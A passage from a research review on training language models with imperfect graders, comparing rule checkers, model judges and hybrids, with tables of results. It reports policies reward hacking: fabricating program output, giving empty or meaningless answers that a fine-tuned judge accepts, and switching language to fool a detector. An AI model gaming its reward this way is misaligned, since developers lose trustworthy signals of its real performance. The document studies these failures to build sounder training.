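In the first outcome, which the researchers call delay, random errors and systematic false negatives slowed learning, but most policies ended near the accuracy of the error-free run. OLMo was a partial exception, since it was still 13.5 points behind when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. At the 50% rate, false negatives hurt OLMo more and false positives hurt Qwen more, which is another reason to doubt that one kind of error is always worse.

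Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every response in English, so its false-negative rate began close to 100%. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then got useful rewards and improved. Policies can learn to avoid false negatives this way only if the grader accepts some correct responses.

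The second outcome is a plateau in accuracy. When the grader accepted near misses, the policies quickly learned to produce them. The false-positive rate was nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy then stopped rising. Some of the earlier improvement may not reflect better arithmetic, because making the untrained Qwen model's sampling less random raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

Tolerances in real checkers are much tighter than 10%, but a tight tolerance can still matter. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already good at getting nearly correct answers. Its accuracy plateaued at a tolerance of one part in 10,000 and collapsed at every other tolerance they tried. Xin's reference cascade and ModelScope's training code also use one part in 10,000, and long decimals allow many near misses.

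The third outcome is collapse, which occurred when the grader accepted every response that contained "python". Both models' scores fell to almost zero. The policies wrote a Python program and made up its output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. In one example, the made-up output was −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637. Rewarding "Certainly" was less harmful because a policy can open with the word and then work through the problem as usual.

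### Why the starting error rate did not predict the outcome

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. Let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that response $y$ would get from a perfect grader. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

In the earlier example of eight rollouts with two correct answers, the advantages were +1.73 for correct rollouts and −0.58 for wrong ones. If a phrase appears in one correct and one wrong rollout, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If the phrase appears only in wrong rollouts, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive value means that responses with the phrase score better than average.

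The researchers then chose about 60 three-word phrases that each already appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses. Roughly half of the phrases had a positive conditional advantage. For each phrase, they trained a separate policy with a grader that accepted any response containing it. Four of these runs show the range of results.

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | What the policy learned | Final accuracy |
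|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | Uses the phrase at each addition | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | Uses the phrase in normal solutions | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | Repeats the prompt and never answers | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | Solves the sums without the phrase | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare, because the policy learned them along with correct solutions. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common, but faded and did no harm if they were rare. Gupta and Joshi say the drop in accuracy follows the product of a phrase's frequency and its conditional advantage, but these four runs don't fit that. The product is negative for "let me verify", which did no harm, and positive for "to the result", which lowered accuracy by over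 20 points.

A developer who measured error rates before training could not have predicted that one of the four graders would destroy the policy. None of the four ever rejects a correct answer, and each initially accepts at most about 15% of wrong ones, so J starts at about 0.85 or higher. By contrast, a grader with a J of 0.5, which accepted half of all wrong answers at random, left OLMo at 87.4%.

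Another comparison, which involved no phrases, supports the same point. The researchers halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted, keeping only those above the reference answer or only those below it. The new grader makes fewer errors on any given set of answers, yet the trained models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A plausible reason is that the safest place to aim is the middle of the accepted range, which is the correct answer when the range is symmetric but a wrong answer when it is one-sided.

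How often the policy produces a trigger can matter more than what the trigger is. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the grader triggered by that word had no effect on it, though it ruined the other two models. Length was also hard to exploit. When the grader accepted any response whose length was within a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only slower.

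Whether a policy exploits a grading error also depends on how reliably the error is rewarded. When "python" earned the reward for only 80% of wrong answers, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, neither policy exploited it, probably because a trick that works half the time earns less than the group's average once the policy solves more than half of the problems. A real generative grader that accepts a trick only occasionally is therefore less dangerous than one that always does, at least if the policy can also earn the reward by solving problems correctly.

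Using a perfect grader at one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct solutions, which earned the reward from both graders.

The three outcomes were stable across three repeats and also appeared with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The experiment is artificial, though, because real graders have several weaknesses at once and developers don't know the triggers in advance. Conditional advantage explains a collapse well, but developers can calculate it only for a trigger they already suspect.

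### Wrong reference answers

When a problem's reference answer is wrong, the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative each time the problem comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026) tested how much damage this does in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

Zhu and Kang began with a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues had replaced the reference answers with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues had found that training on these answers still scored within 5 points of training on correct ones on MATH-500. But when Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers, eight were right. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used Math-Verify and GPT-5 to look for matches. Removing the matches cut the dataset by 16.4%, the figure Gupta and Joshi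 cite, and left 12,769 problems.

The cleaned set may still contain some correct answers. If the true share were 16.4%, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. However, a final check of 100 examples by hand found no mistakes. Any remaining correct answers would make wrong references look less harmful than they are.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct references, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than training with a reward for putting any answer in a box. The average drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

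The wrong references were the policy's own common mistakes, so it received about two and a half times as much reward with them as with correct references. Training made those mistakes more likely. The trained policy still solved more problems than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but the share it solved with several attempts was up to 6.1 percentage points lower. Random integers as references did more harm, reducing accuracy to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Hardly any answer matches a random integer, so the few rewards presumably went to lucky guesses, each of which got a large advantage as the only rewarded attempt at its problem.

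When half of the references were wrong, five alternatives to plain GRPO failed to close the gap. One of them, the correction based on the false-negative rate, failed even with the true error rate. It assumes the same rate on every problem, but here the references were right on half of the problems and wrong on the other half, so no single factor can work for both halves.

Zhu and Kang also checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. These mistakes were natural human errors, so wrong answers supplied by a model aren't the only kind that hurt training.

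This paper and *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* report similar losses on MATH-500, though their titles suggest a sharper conflict. Lv and colleagues found that reversing 40% of rewards lowered the score by 3.8 points, and Zhu and Kang found that making half of the reference answers wrong lowered it by a little over 3. The main difference is that Lv and colleagues compare the loss with a rise of about 70 points from the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang compare it with what a reward for formatting alone could achieve.

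### When random rewards improve a policy

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which were unrelated to its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so the theory predicts no improvement on average. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

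Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far an update can shift a rollout's probability. Random advantages should cancel out over many rollouts, but clipping cuts off some of the changes and can leave a bias towards the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason by writing code, which is associated with correct answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for another explanation, that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. When the researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. This is strong evidence that memorization affects results on MATH-500, though the new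 problems also differ in kind from the old ones.

Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe a third study that calculates that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn from, and finds gains in strong models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that Llama also benefits from uninformative rewards on two kinds of logic task, and argues that such rewards work when a model is already well suited to the task.

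Chance also affects the outcome, so a single run that improves under random rewards is weak evidence for any conclusion. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) repeated random-reward training on many saved versions of several models. Across 12 versions from one model's pretraining, correct rewards improved the score in 22 of 24 runs, while random rewards improved it in 28 of 96 and lowered it in 59. In one Qwen2.5 setting, the score rose in four runs and fell in four.

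These results weaken many claims that training tolerates grading errors. If a grader with no information can produce 21.4 of the 29.1 points of improvement, a bad grader will look good on the same model and benchmark, because at most 7.7 points depend on its verdicts. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the problem is widespread. It applies directly to the runs by Lv and colleagues, in which Qwen models tolerated grading errors on MATH-500 but Llama did not. Researchers can correct for this by training the same model with random rewards and with a reward for formatting, and counting only the improvement beyond those.

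Zhu and Kang's comparison is more reliable because it includes a formatting reward and some problems published after the model. The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues are more reliable still, because the policies could not have memorised sums that a program had just generated, and OLMo plateaued and collapsed under the same triggers as Qwen.

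## Training runs with real graders

Researchers know which verdicts are wrong when they inject errors into a trusted grader, but not when they use a real one. To study real graders, they train the same policy with different graders and infer from the results which errors mattered. Training with a model grader worked better than training with the rule checker in some of these comparisons and much worse in others, and a few model graders ruined the policy.

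### Putting a model behind the rules

Huang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on two mathematics datasets and one general science dataset. Each step used 1,024 problems with eight rollouts per problem, and a run took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs. On each dataset, one run used Math-Verify alone to assign rewards, and the others used a hybrid grader that backed up Math-Verify with a model.

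| Grader | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Hybrid with an untuned 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Hybrid with general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Hybrid with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The mathematics columns give average accuracy on six benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint. The science column gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

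Rules alone produced most of the improvement on DeepScaleR, raising average accuracy by 14.0 points, compared with 16.3 for the best hybrid. That hybrid combined Math-Verify with the small distilled DeepSeek model, which had not been trained as a grader. In the static tests on this dataset, adding the model raised recall only from 93.5% to 96.8%, so the extra 2.3 points in the policy's accuracy are surprisingly large. Accepting a few more answers may let the policy learn from problems on which Math-Verify had rejected every rollout. Grading with the model as well lengthened training by 25.7%, but Huang and colleagues report that further training on rules alone did not close the gap.

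Part of the 2.3 points may be luck. More than a third of the lead comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and the lead on MATH-500 amounts to 12 problems. Results on individual benchmarks were also inconsistent across training sets. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the general-verifier hybrid beat the rules by 5.5 points after training on DeepScaleR but lost to them by 3.3 points after training on Skywork-OR1. Still, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the two hybrids that the policy did not exploit beat the rules in all four comparisons.

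The science runs suggest that a policy can learn a good deal from a checker that rejects many correct answers. In the static tests, Math-Verify rejected 53% of the correct science answers, compared with about 6% on DeepScaleR. Yet the policy trained on its verdicts gained 5 points on GPQA-Diamond, and the policy trained with the general-verifier hybrid scored only 3.6 points, or seven questions, higher than it did. This fits the experiments with injected errors, in which systematic false negatives did little lasting harm.

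The mathematics scores may slightly understate the performance of policies trained with hybrid graders, because the evaluation script builds on the Qwen team's rule-based one. A policy trained with a rule-based grader learns to write answers that rules can parse. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add an answer box just to pass Math-Verify. Training with a hybrid grader puts less pressure on a policy to do this, so a rule-based benchmark could mark some of its correct answers wrong.

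### A grader that the policy learned to exploit

R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is the same distilled model after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's judgements, which improved its precision and recall. As the grader in training, it did worse than the untuned version. In the DeepScaleR run by Huang and colleagues, the training reward jumped at around step 450, but the oracle reward from GPT-4o did not. The oracle reward then fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to give answers with no content, either a single character or a long run of meaningless text. The score of 55.6 in the table doesn't show the collapse because it comes from the run's best checkpoint.

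The same grader failed on the other two datasets, at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on general science. In the science run, the gap between the two rewards reached about 0.2, so roughly one answer in five earned a reward that it would not have earned under GPT-4o. Using the grader in a hybrid with Math-Verify did not prevent the failure, because the hybrid passes answers that Math-Verify rejects, including empty ones, to the grader.

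It is harder to explain why the policy exploited this grader and not the others. In static tests with worthless answers, the untuned model accepted 23.6% of those made of an empty symbol and 20.8% of those made of meaningless text. The fine-tuned model accepted 29.5% and 10.6%, so it was not clearly weaker against the two tricks the policy found. Huang and colleagues suggest their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the untuned model, but the policy that exploited the fine-tuned model started from the same base model as the others and trained on the same data.

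Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because policies exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and general-verifier in none of three. The difference may lie in how consistently each grader accepts a particular worthless answer. An average of 29.5% could mean that a grader accepts any empty symbol about three times in ten, or that it nearly always accepts one symbol and rejects the rest. Egashira and colleagues found that policies exploited a trigger that always worked but ignored one that worked half the time, so a grader that nearly always accepts one symbol would be much more dangerous. Measuring the acceptance rate of each worthless answer separately would test this.

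GPT-4o, the oracle in these runs, is also a generative grader. If a policy found a wrong answer that both graders accepted, the training and oracle rewards would rise together without a gap. GPT-4o rejected most of the empty answers here, and the collapse is also visible in the falling benchmark scores, which don't depend on its verdicts. In the runs that looked healthy, though, a close match between the two rewards doesn't rule out errors that GPT-4o shares with the training grader.

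Huang and colleagues also ran a hybrid with xVerify-3B, the discriminative grader that had rejected nearly all worthless answers. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout, a net difference of at most four answers in 1,000. This is a difference between two averages, so false positives and false negatives can cancel out in it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% at step 550, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other DeepScaleR runs. The reported results end only about 100 steps after the point where the fine-tuned grader failed.

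According to Gupta and Joshi, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a policy that exploited a similar weakness. It collapsed into giving nearly the same empty response to every problem because its model judge accepted that response.

### Replacing the rules with a model

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* also trained on DeepScaleR, but used a model's verdicts as the whole reward rather than as a second check. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

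| Policy | Before training | Rules | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |

Every policy scored lower on average when trained with model rewards than with rule-based rewards, and model rewards did worse in 22 of the 24 comparisons on single benchmarks. Llama scored lower after training with model rewards than before it. With eight attempts at each problem, it also solved only 16.4% of them, down from 23.2% before training.

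The paper's static test on MATH-500 suggests why. The model grader in that test had a Youden's J of at most 0.035, and it may have judged solutions without seeing the reference answer. If the grader in the training runs was similar, the policies received almost no information about which answers were correct. The results resemble those of training with random rewards, which helped Qwen models but not Llama. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.5 points from the model grader's verdicts, about half of what it gained from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments, although the two set-ups differed.

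The comparison is therefore good evidence that a poor model grader is worse than rules, but it provides little evidence about a good one. The DeepSeek policy is a partial exception, since the model's rewards came within 1.2 points of the rules. That policy already answered 83% of MATH-500 correctly before training, so even a lenient grader would mostly have rewarded correct answers on similar problems.

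### Short answers and mathematical objects

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Meta researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each of three graders on two datasets. DeepScaleR's answers are mostly numbers and simple expressions. The Principia Collection has about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are mathematical objects such as matrices and piecewise functions. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps with 32 rollouts per problem, and the researchers chose its best checkpoint on a separate validation set.

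| Training data | Grader | PrincipiaBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (None) | – | 11.3 | 12.5 | 10.2 | 13.3 |
| DeepScaleR | Math-Verify | 24.1 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| DeepScaleR | general-verifier | 25.8 | 25.0 | 23.1 | 29.9 |
| DeepScaleR | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 30.5 |
| Principia | Math-Verify | 14.9 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 16.3 |
| Principia | general-verifier | 8.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 9.5 |
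| Principia | GPT-OSS-120B | 29.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 31.8 |

PrincipiaBench has four parts and tests mathematical objects. The other four tests are the two AIME competitions and two sets of multiple-choice questions. (For GPT-OSS-120B on DeepScaleR, the paper prints a PrincipiaBench average of 27.42, but the four parts average 26.42.)

When models were trained on DeepScaleR, the choice of grader made little difference. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader gave scores 1.8 points higher across the eight tests than training with the rule-based checker, and nearly half of that difference came from one part of PrincipiaBench. When models were trained on the Principia Collection, the difference was 15.5 points.

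The AIME scores on the Principia Collection are the most surprising. Training with Math-Verify cut both scores by more than half, even though AIME answers are integers that a test program can mark reliably. A checker that only missed correct answers should have slowed learning without making the policy worse at competition problems. But Math-Verify also accepts some wrong answers of this kind, and people found 88 of them in the paper's sample of its disagreements with o3. If the policy learned to write expressions that Math-Verify wrongly accepts, its reward could have risen while its mathematics got worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task on which a policy exploited a deterministic checker, and the training reward began to diverge from the true reward at about step 250.

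General-verifier did even more damage, leaving the policy worse on average than before training. The researchers suggest that even a slightly imperfect grader can seriously harm training, but a moderate error rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the disputed answers for which it gave a usable verdict, general-verifier's error counts imply a Youden's J of almost 0.8, and random errors at that rate would only slow learning. An exploitable error is a more likely cause, since general-verifier accepted up to 28.5% of one kind of worthless answer in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Inspecting rollouts from late in this run would show whether the policy exploited such an error.

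GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in this comparison. It had written the Principia problems and answered each one eight times. It had also judged which of its answers were equivalent, and the majority answer became the reference, so a policy could be rewarded for reproducing GPT-OSS-120B's own mistakes. Those mistakes can't have dominated the reward, because the policy improved on AIME about as much as it did when trained on DeepScaleR.

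In further experiments from the same paper, graders scored several responses side by side. Policies based on Qwen3-1.7B did better with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as the grader than with Math-Verify, especially after training on problems whose answers are hard to verify. The researchers found that the grader had to be clearly stronger than the policy. Graders trained on the policy's own responses worked better than those trained on other models' responses, and better than GPT-OSS-120B with only a prompt.

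### How well test accuracy predicts training results

Yan and colleagues tested whether graders that score well on their benchmark, VerifyBench, also provide good rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath-103K, a large set of difficult mathematics problems, with Math-Verify and four language models as graders. The two most accurate models, gpt-oss-20b (94.8%) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%), gave clear improvements on three mathematics benchmarks. According to Gupta and Joshi, the two less accurate models, Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Llama-3.2-3B (61.0%), pushed the policy below its starting point.

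Half of the responses in VerifyBench are correct and half are wrong, so a grader's accuracy is the average of its success rates on the two halves:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{(1-\rho^-) + (1-\rho^+)}{2} = \frac{1+J}{2}$$

Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy of 81.1% corresponds to a J of 0.62, and Llama-3.2-3B's to a J of 0.22. If the graders' errors had been random, both policies should still have improved, but more slowly. Both policies got worse, so either they learned to exploit the graders' errors, or the graders were much less accurate on the policies' answers than on the benchmark's.

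The second explanation is plausible because VerifyBench covers more than mathematics. Math-Verify scores well below Qwen3-1.7B on the whole benchmark but slightly above it on numerical answers (85.6% against 83.2%). A developer who chose the grader with the better overall score could easily get the worse one for a dataset with numerical answers.

The results give no precise threshold either, because Yan and colleagues tested no model with an accuracy between 81% and 92%. With only four models, accuracy is also hard to separate from size and model family. Still, large differences in grader strength do affect results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained to write Python programs reached a best reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

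Among graders that are already fairly good, greater accuracy has brought little further benefit in training. Huang and colleagues' training runs on DeepScaleR show this when compared with their static tests on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

| Model in the hybrid | Precision | Recall | Policy's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned distilled 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.69 | 0.58 | 55.6, then collapse |
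| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.80 | 57.0 |

General-verifier recovered 80% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had missed, and the untuned model recovered only half, but the policies finished within 0.3 points of each other. Math-Verify had missed so few answers on this dataset that the difference in recall affected only about 2% of all correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for xVerify, which is far more accurate than Math-Verify in static tests but improved a policy by only 0.8 points more. Static tests are thus useful for rejecting graders that score poorly, but a high score doesn't show that a grader will remain reliable during training.

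### Why the rankings differ

The hybrids beat the rules on the same dataset where direct model rewards did worse than the rules, partly because a hybrid protects the policy from a model's false negatives. The untuned model that gave Huang and colleagues their best result would have rejected 22.6% of the correct DeepScaleR answers if used alone, so it would probably have been a worse reward than the rules.

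But a hybrid of the rules and the model grader from the MATH-500 test would still have been a poor reward, because it would have kept all 168 of the model's false positives. Suppose, as before, that 52% of those 500 answers were correct. The rules then had a J of 0.80 and the model a J of about zero. With those false positives and at most 52 false negatives, the hybrid would have had a J between 0.10 and 0.30. The policy would have learned more from it than from the model alone, but much less than from the rules alone.

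The kind of answer matters partly because rule-based checkers make far more mistakes on matrices and piecewise functions than on numbers, which leaves a strong model grader more to correct.

Exploits also earn relatively more reward on harder problems. Suppose a grader accepts a trick 28% of the time. If the policy solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, the trick earns less than the group's average and training discourages it. The same trick earns nearly three times as much as honest attempts on a problem that the policy solves only 10% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Base scored only 11.3% on PrincipiaBench before training, so the Principia Collection probably contained many problems that the policy rarely solved. This could explain why general-verifier worked well on DeepScaleR and ruined the policy on the Principia Collection. It also means that a training run without exploits on easy problems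 is weak evidence that a grader is safe on hard ones.

### What one run per grader can show

Most of these comparisons appear to rest on a single training run per combination of grader and data, and chance can decide whether a policy finds an exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that in *AdvJudge-Zero*, a study of attacks on model judges, 5 of 10 runs on MATH that differed only in random seed collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A grader that fails in half its runs will pass a single trial half the time and three trials in a row one time in eight. The clean run with xVerify-3B is therefore encouraging but can't show that discriminative graders are safe in general.

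Huang and colleagues reported results from the best checkpoint, which they chose using the same benchmarks. This favours runs whose scores fluctuate. A developer who stopped the exploited run at step 600 would have had a much worse model than the table suggests.

These comparisons of rules and model graders also cover a narrow range of policies. All are Qwen models or distilled models built on Qwen, except for Llama-3.2-3B, and none has more than 7 billion parameters. Llama is also the only policy in its table that performed worse after training on model rewards than before, so the Qwen results may understate the harm weak graders do. Stronger policies could find exploits that these missed.

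The largest differences between graders, such as 31.8 against 16.3 on the Principia Collection, are unlikely to be due to chance. Differences of two or three points could be, and those matter most when a developer is deciding whether to add a model to a rule checker for ordinary competition problems. None of these experiments trained the same policy both with a model grader alone and with that grader rechecking every answer the rule checker rejected, so the benefit of the hybrid design is still an inference from static error rates.

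## Using both graders together

The simplest way to combine the graders is to have a model recheck the answers that the rules reject. A model can also rank answers without overruling the rules, or a developer can use its verdicts only to estimate how often the rules are wrong.

### A second verdict on rejections

A hybrid grader repairs some of the rules' false negatives but adds the model's false positives to those of the rules. Let $s$ be the share of wrongly rejected correct answers that the model recovers, and $f$ the share of rejected wrong answers that it accepts. Youden's J then changes by

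$$J_{\text{hybrid}} - J_{\text{rules}} = \rho^-_r\,s - (1-\rho^+_r)\,f.$$

In the batch of 1,000 rollouts, the rules missed 11.1% of the correct answers. The model recovered all of these but also accepted 5.5% of the wrong answers the rules had rejected, so J rose from 0.89 to 0.94. If the rules had missed only 3% of the correct answers, adding the same model would have lowered J by about 0.02.

A more careful model that recovered 90% of the wrongly rejected answers and accepted 3% of the wrong ones would raise J only if the rules missed more than about 3% of correct answers. Math-Verify misses about 6% on DeepScaleR, so such a model would raise J there, but by less than 0.03. The break-even point is higher for a weak policy on hard problems, because false positives harm GRPO more there.

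Xu and colleagues built TinyV by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 159,000 answers, half of them correct. Language models labeled the answers, some of which were variants that Qwen2.5-72B generated to look different from the reference. TinyV takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer as input and outputs only "True" or "False". A version that generated reasoning first was too slow to use in training.

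They then trained two policies with GRPO on 5,000 Big-Math problems, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV re-examining its rejections.

| Policy | Grader | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules, then TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
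| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules, then TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

The policies also improved faster with TinyV, which added only 6% overhead to training. Huang and colleagues' hybrid added 25.7% to training time with a grading model of the same size, but that model wrote out its reasoning.

Most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math, 250 problems that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose by only 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose by 1.6 points, which amounts to solving four more AMC problems, since the changes on the other two benchmarks cancel out. The training problems also favoured TinyV, because the researchers had picked ones on which the rules produced false negatives.

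The benchmarks also had different graders, a language model for HardVerify-Math and Prime Verifier for the rest. The policies may have become better at problems with awkward answers, or they may have learned to write answers that language models accept. Having people grade Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the 25 or so extra problems it solved would show which.

Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported. Even if the rate is low before training, a policy can raise it by learning which wrong answers the grader accepts.

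xVerify's small benefit as a reward, 0.8 points over Math-Verify, makes more sense in light of the formula. A policy that trains under rules learns to write answers the rules can parse, so $\rho^-_r$ falls and a better grader has less to repair. Its false positives remain. A second verdict should therefore help most early in training, or whenever the policy starts to solve problems whose answers the rules can't handle.

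### A graded score inside the rules' verdict

HERO, a method from Tao and colleagues, keeps the rules' verdict and uses a model only to rank answers that received the same verdict. The model is AceMath-7B-RM, a scalar reward model. HERO rescales these scores separately among the accepted and the rejected rollouts on a problem, so that the lowest score in each set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $u_i$ is the rescaled score of rollout $i$, its reward is

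$$r_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,u_i & \text{if the rules reject it,}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta\,u_i & \text{if the rules accept it.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so the reward model can't give a rejected answer a higher reward than an accepted one.

The comparison that motivated this design used the same 750 responses to HardVerify-Math problems on which the three rule checkers had such different recall.

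| Grader | Recall | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl's module based on Math-Verify | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 3 or more | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

At every threshold, the reward model distinguishes correct from incorrect answers less well than Verl's module, the best of the three rule checkers, but better than the other two. Its scores therefore contain useful information, which HERO can use without relying on them to determine correctness.

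The effect of the reward model's scores depends on the group. Suppose the rules accept two of eight rollouts and the scores are evenly spread within the accepted and rejected sets. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.1, the two accepted rollouts get advantages of about 1.9 and 1.5, and the six rejected ones get between −0.3 and −0.8. If the rules reject a correct answer and the reward model ranks it first among the rejected ones, HERO reduces the penalty, but the answer still gets a negative advantage.

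When the rules reject all eight rollouts, the policy learns nothing from the group under ordinary GRPO. HERO gives the rollouts slightly different rewards, and if the training program then divides by the standard deviation, small differences produce advantages as large as big differences would. With evenly spread scores, the top rollout gets an advantage of about 1.5 whether $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 1. On such problems the policy in effect learns from the reward model alone. This can reward a correct answer that the rules missed, but it can also reward the most persuasive of eight wrong ones. The evidence on this risk is limited. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a reward model that scores individual steps. Policies hacked it when it supplied the whole reward, but not when the training program used it only on problems where every rollout failed.

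HERO also gives each problem a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the reward model's scores vary more. Multiplying all of a group's rewards by the same weight has no effect if GRPO then divides by their standard deviation. The weight matters only if the program applies it to the advantages afterwards or skips the division.

Tao and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 2,000 problems whose answers were easy to verify, hard to verify or a mixture. On two test sets with hard-to-verify answers, the policy scored 66.3 with HERO, 57.1 with rules alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Simply blending the two rewards had made training unstable. HERO's 9.2-point lead over rules alone is large, but a language model judged these test sets, so part of the lead could reflect how the answers were written. The result also comes from a reward model that had no reference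 answer. A generative grader that has the reference could fill the same role, and would probably accept fewer wrong answers that sound persuasive.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

If a developer knows a grader's error rates, the training program can adjust for them without changing any verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* derives two ways to do this, both for random errors. The backward correction applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each reward, solving $\rho^+ + J r^*$ for the correct reward:

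$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r}-\rho^+}{J}$$

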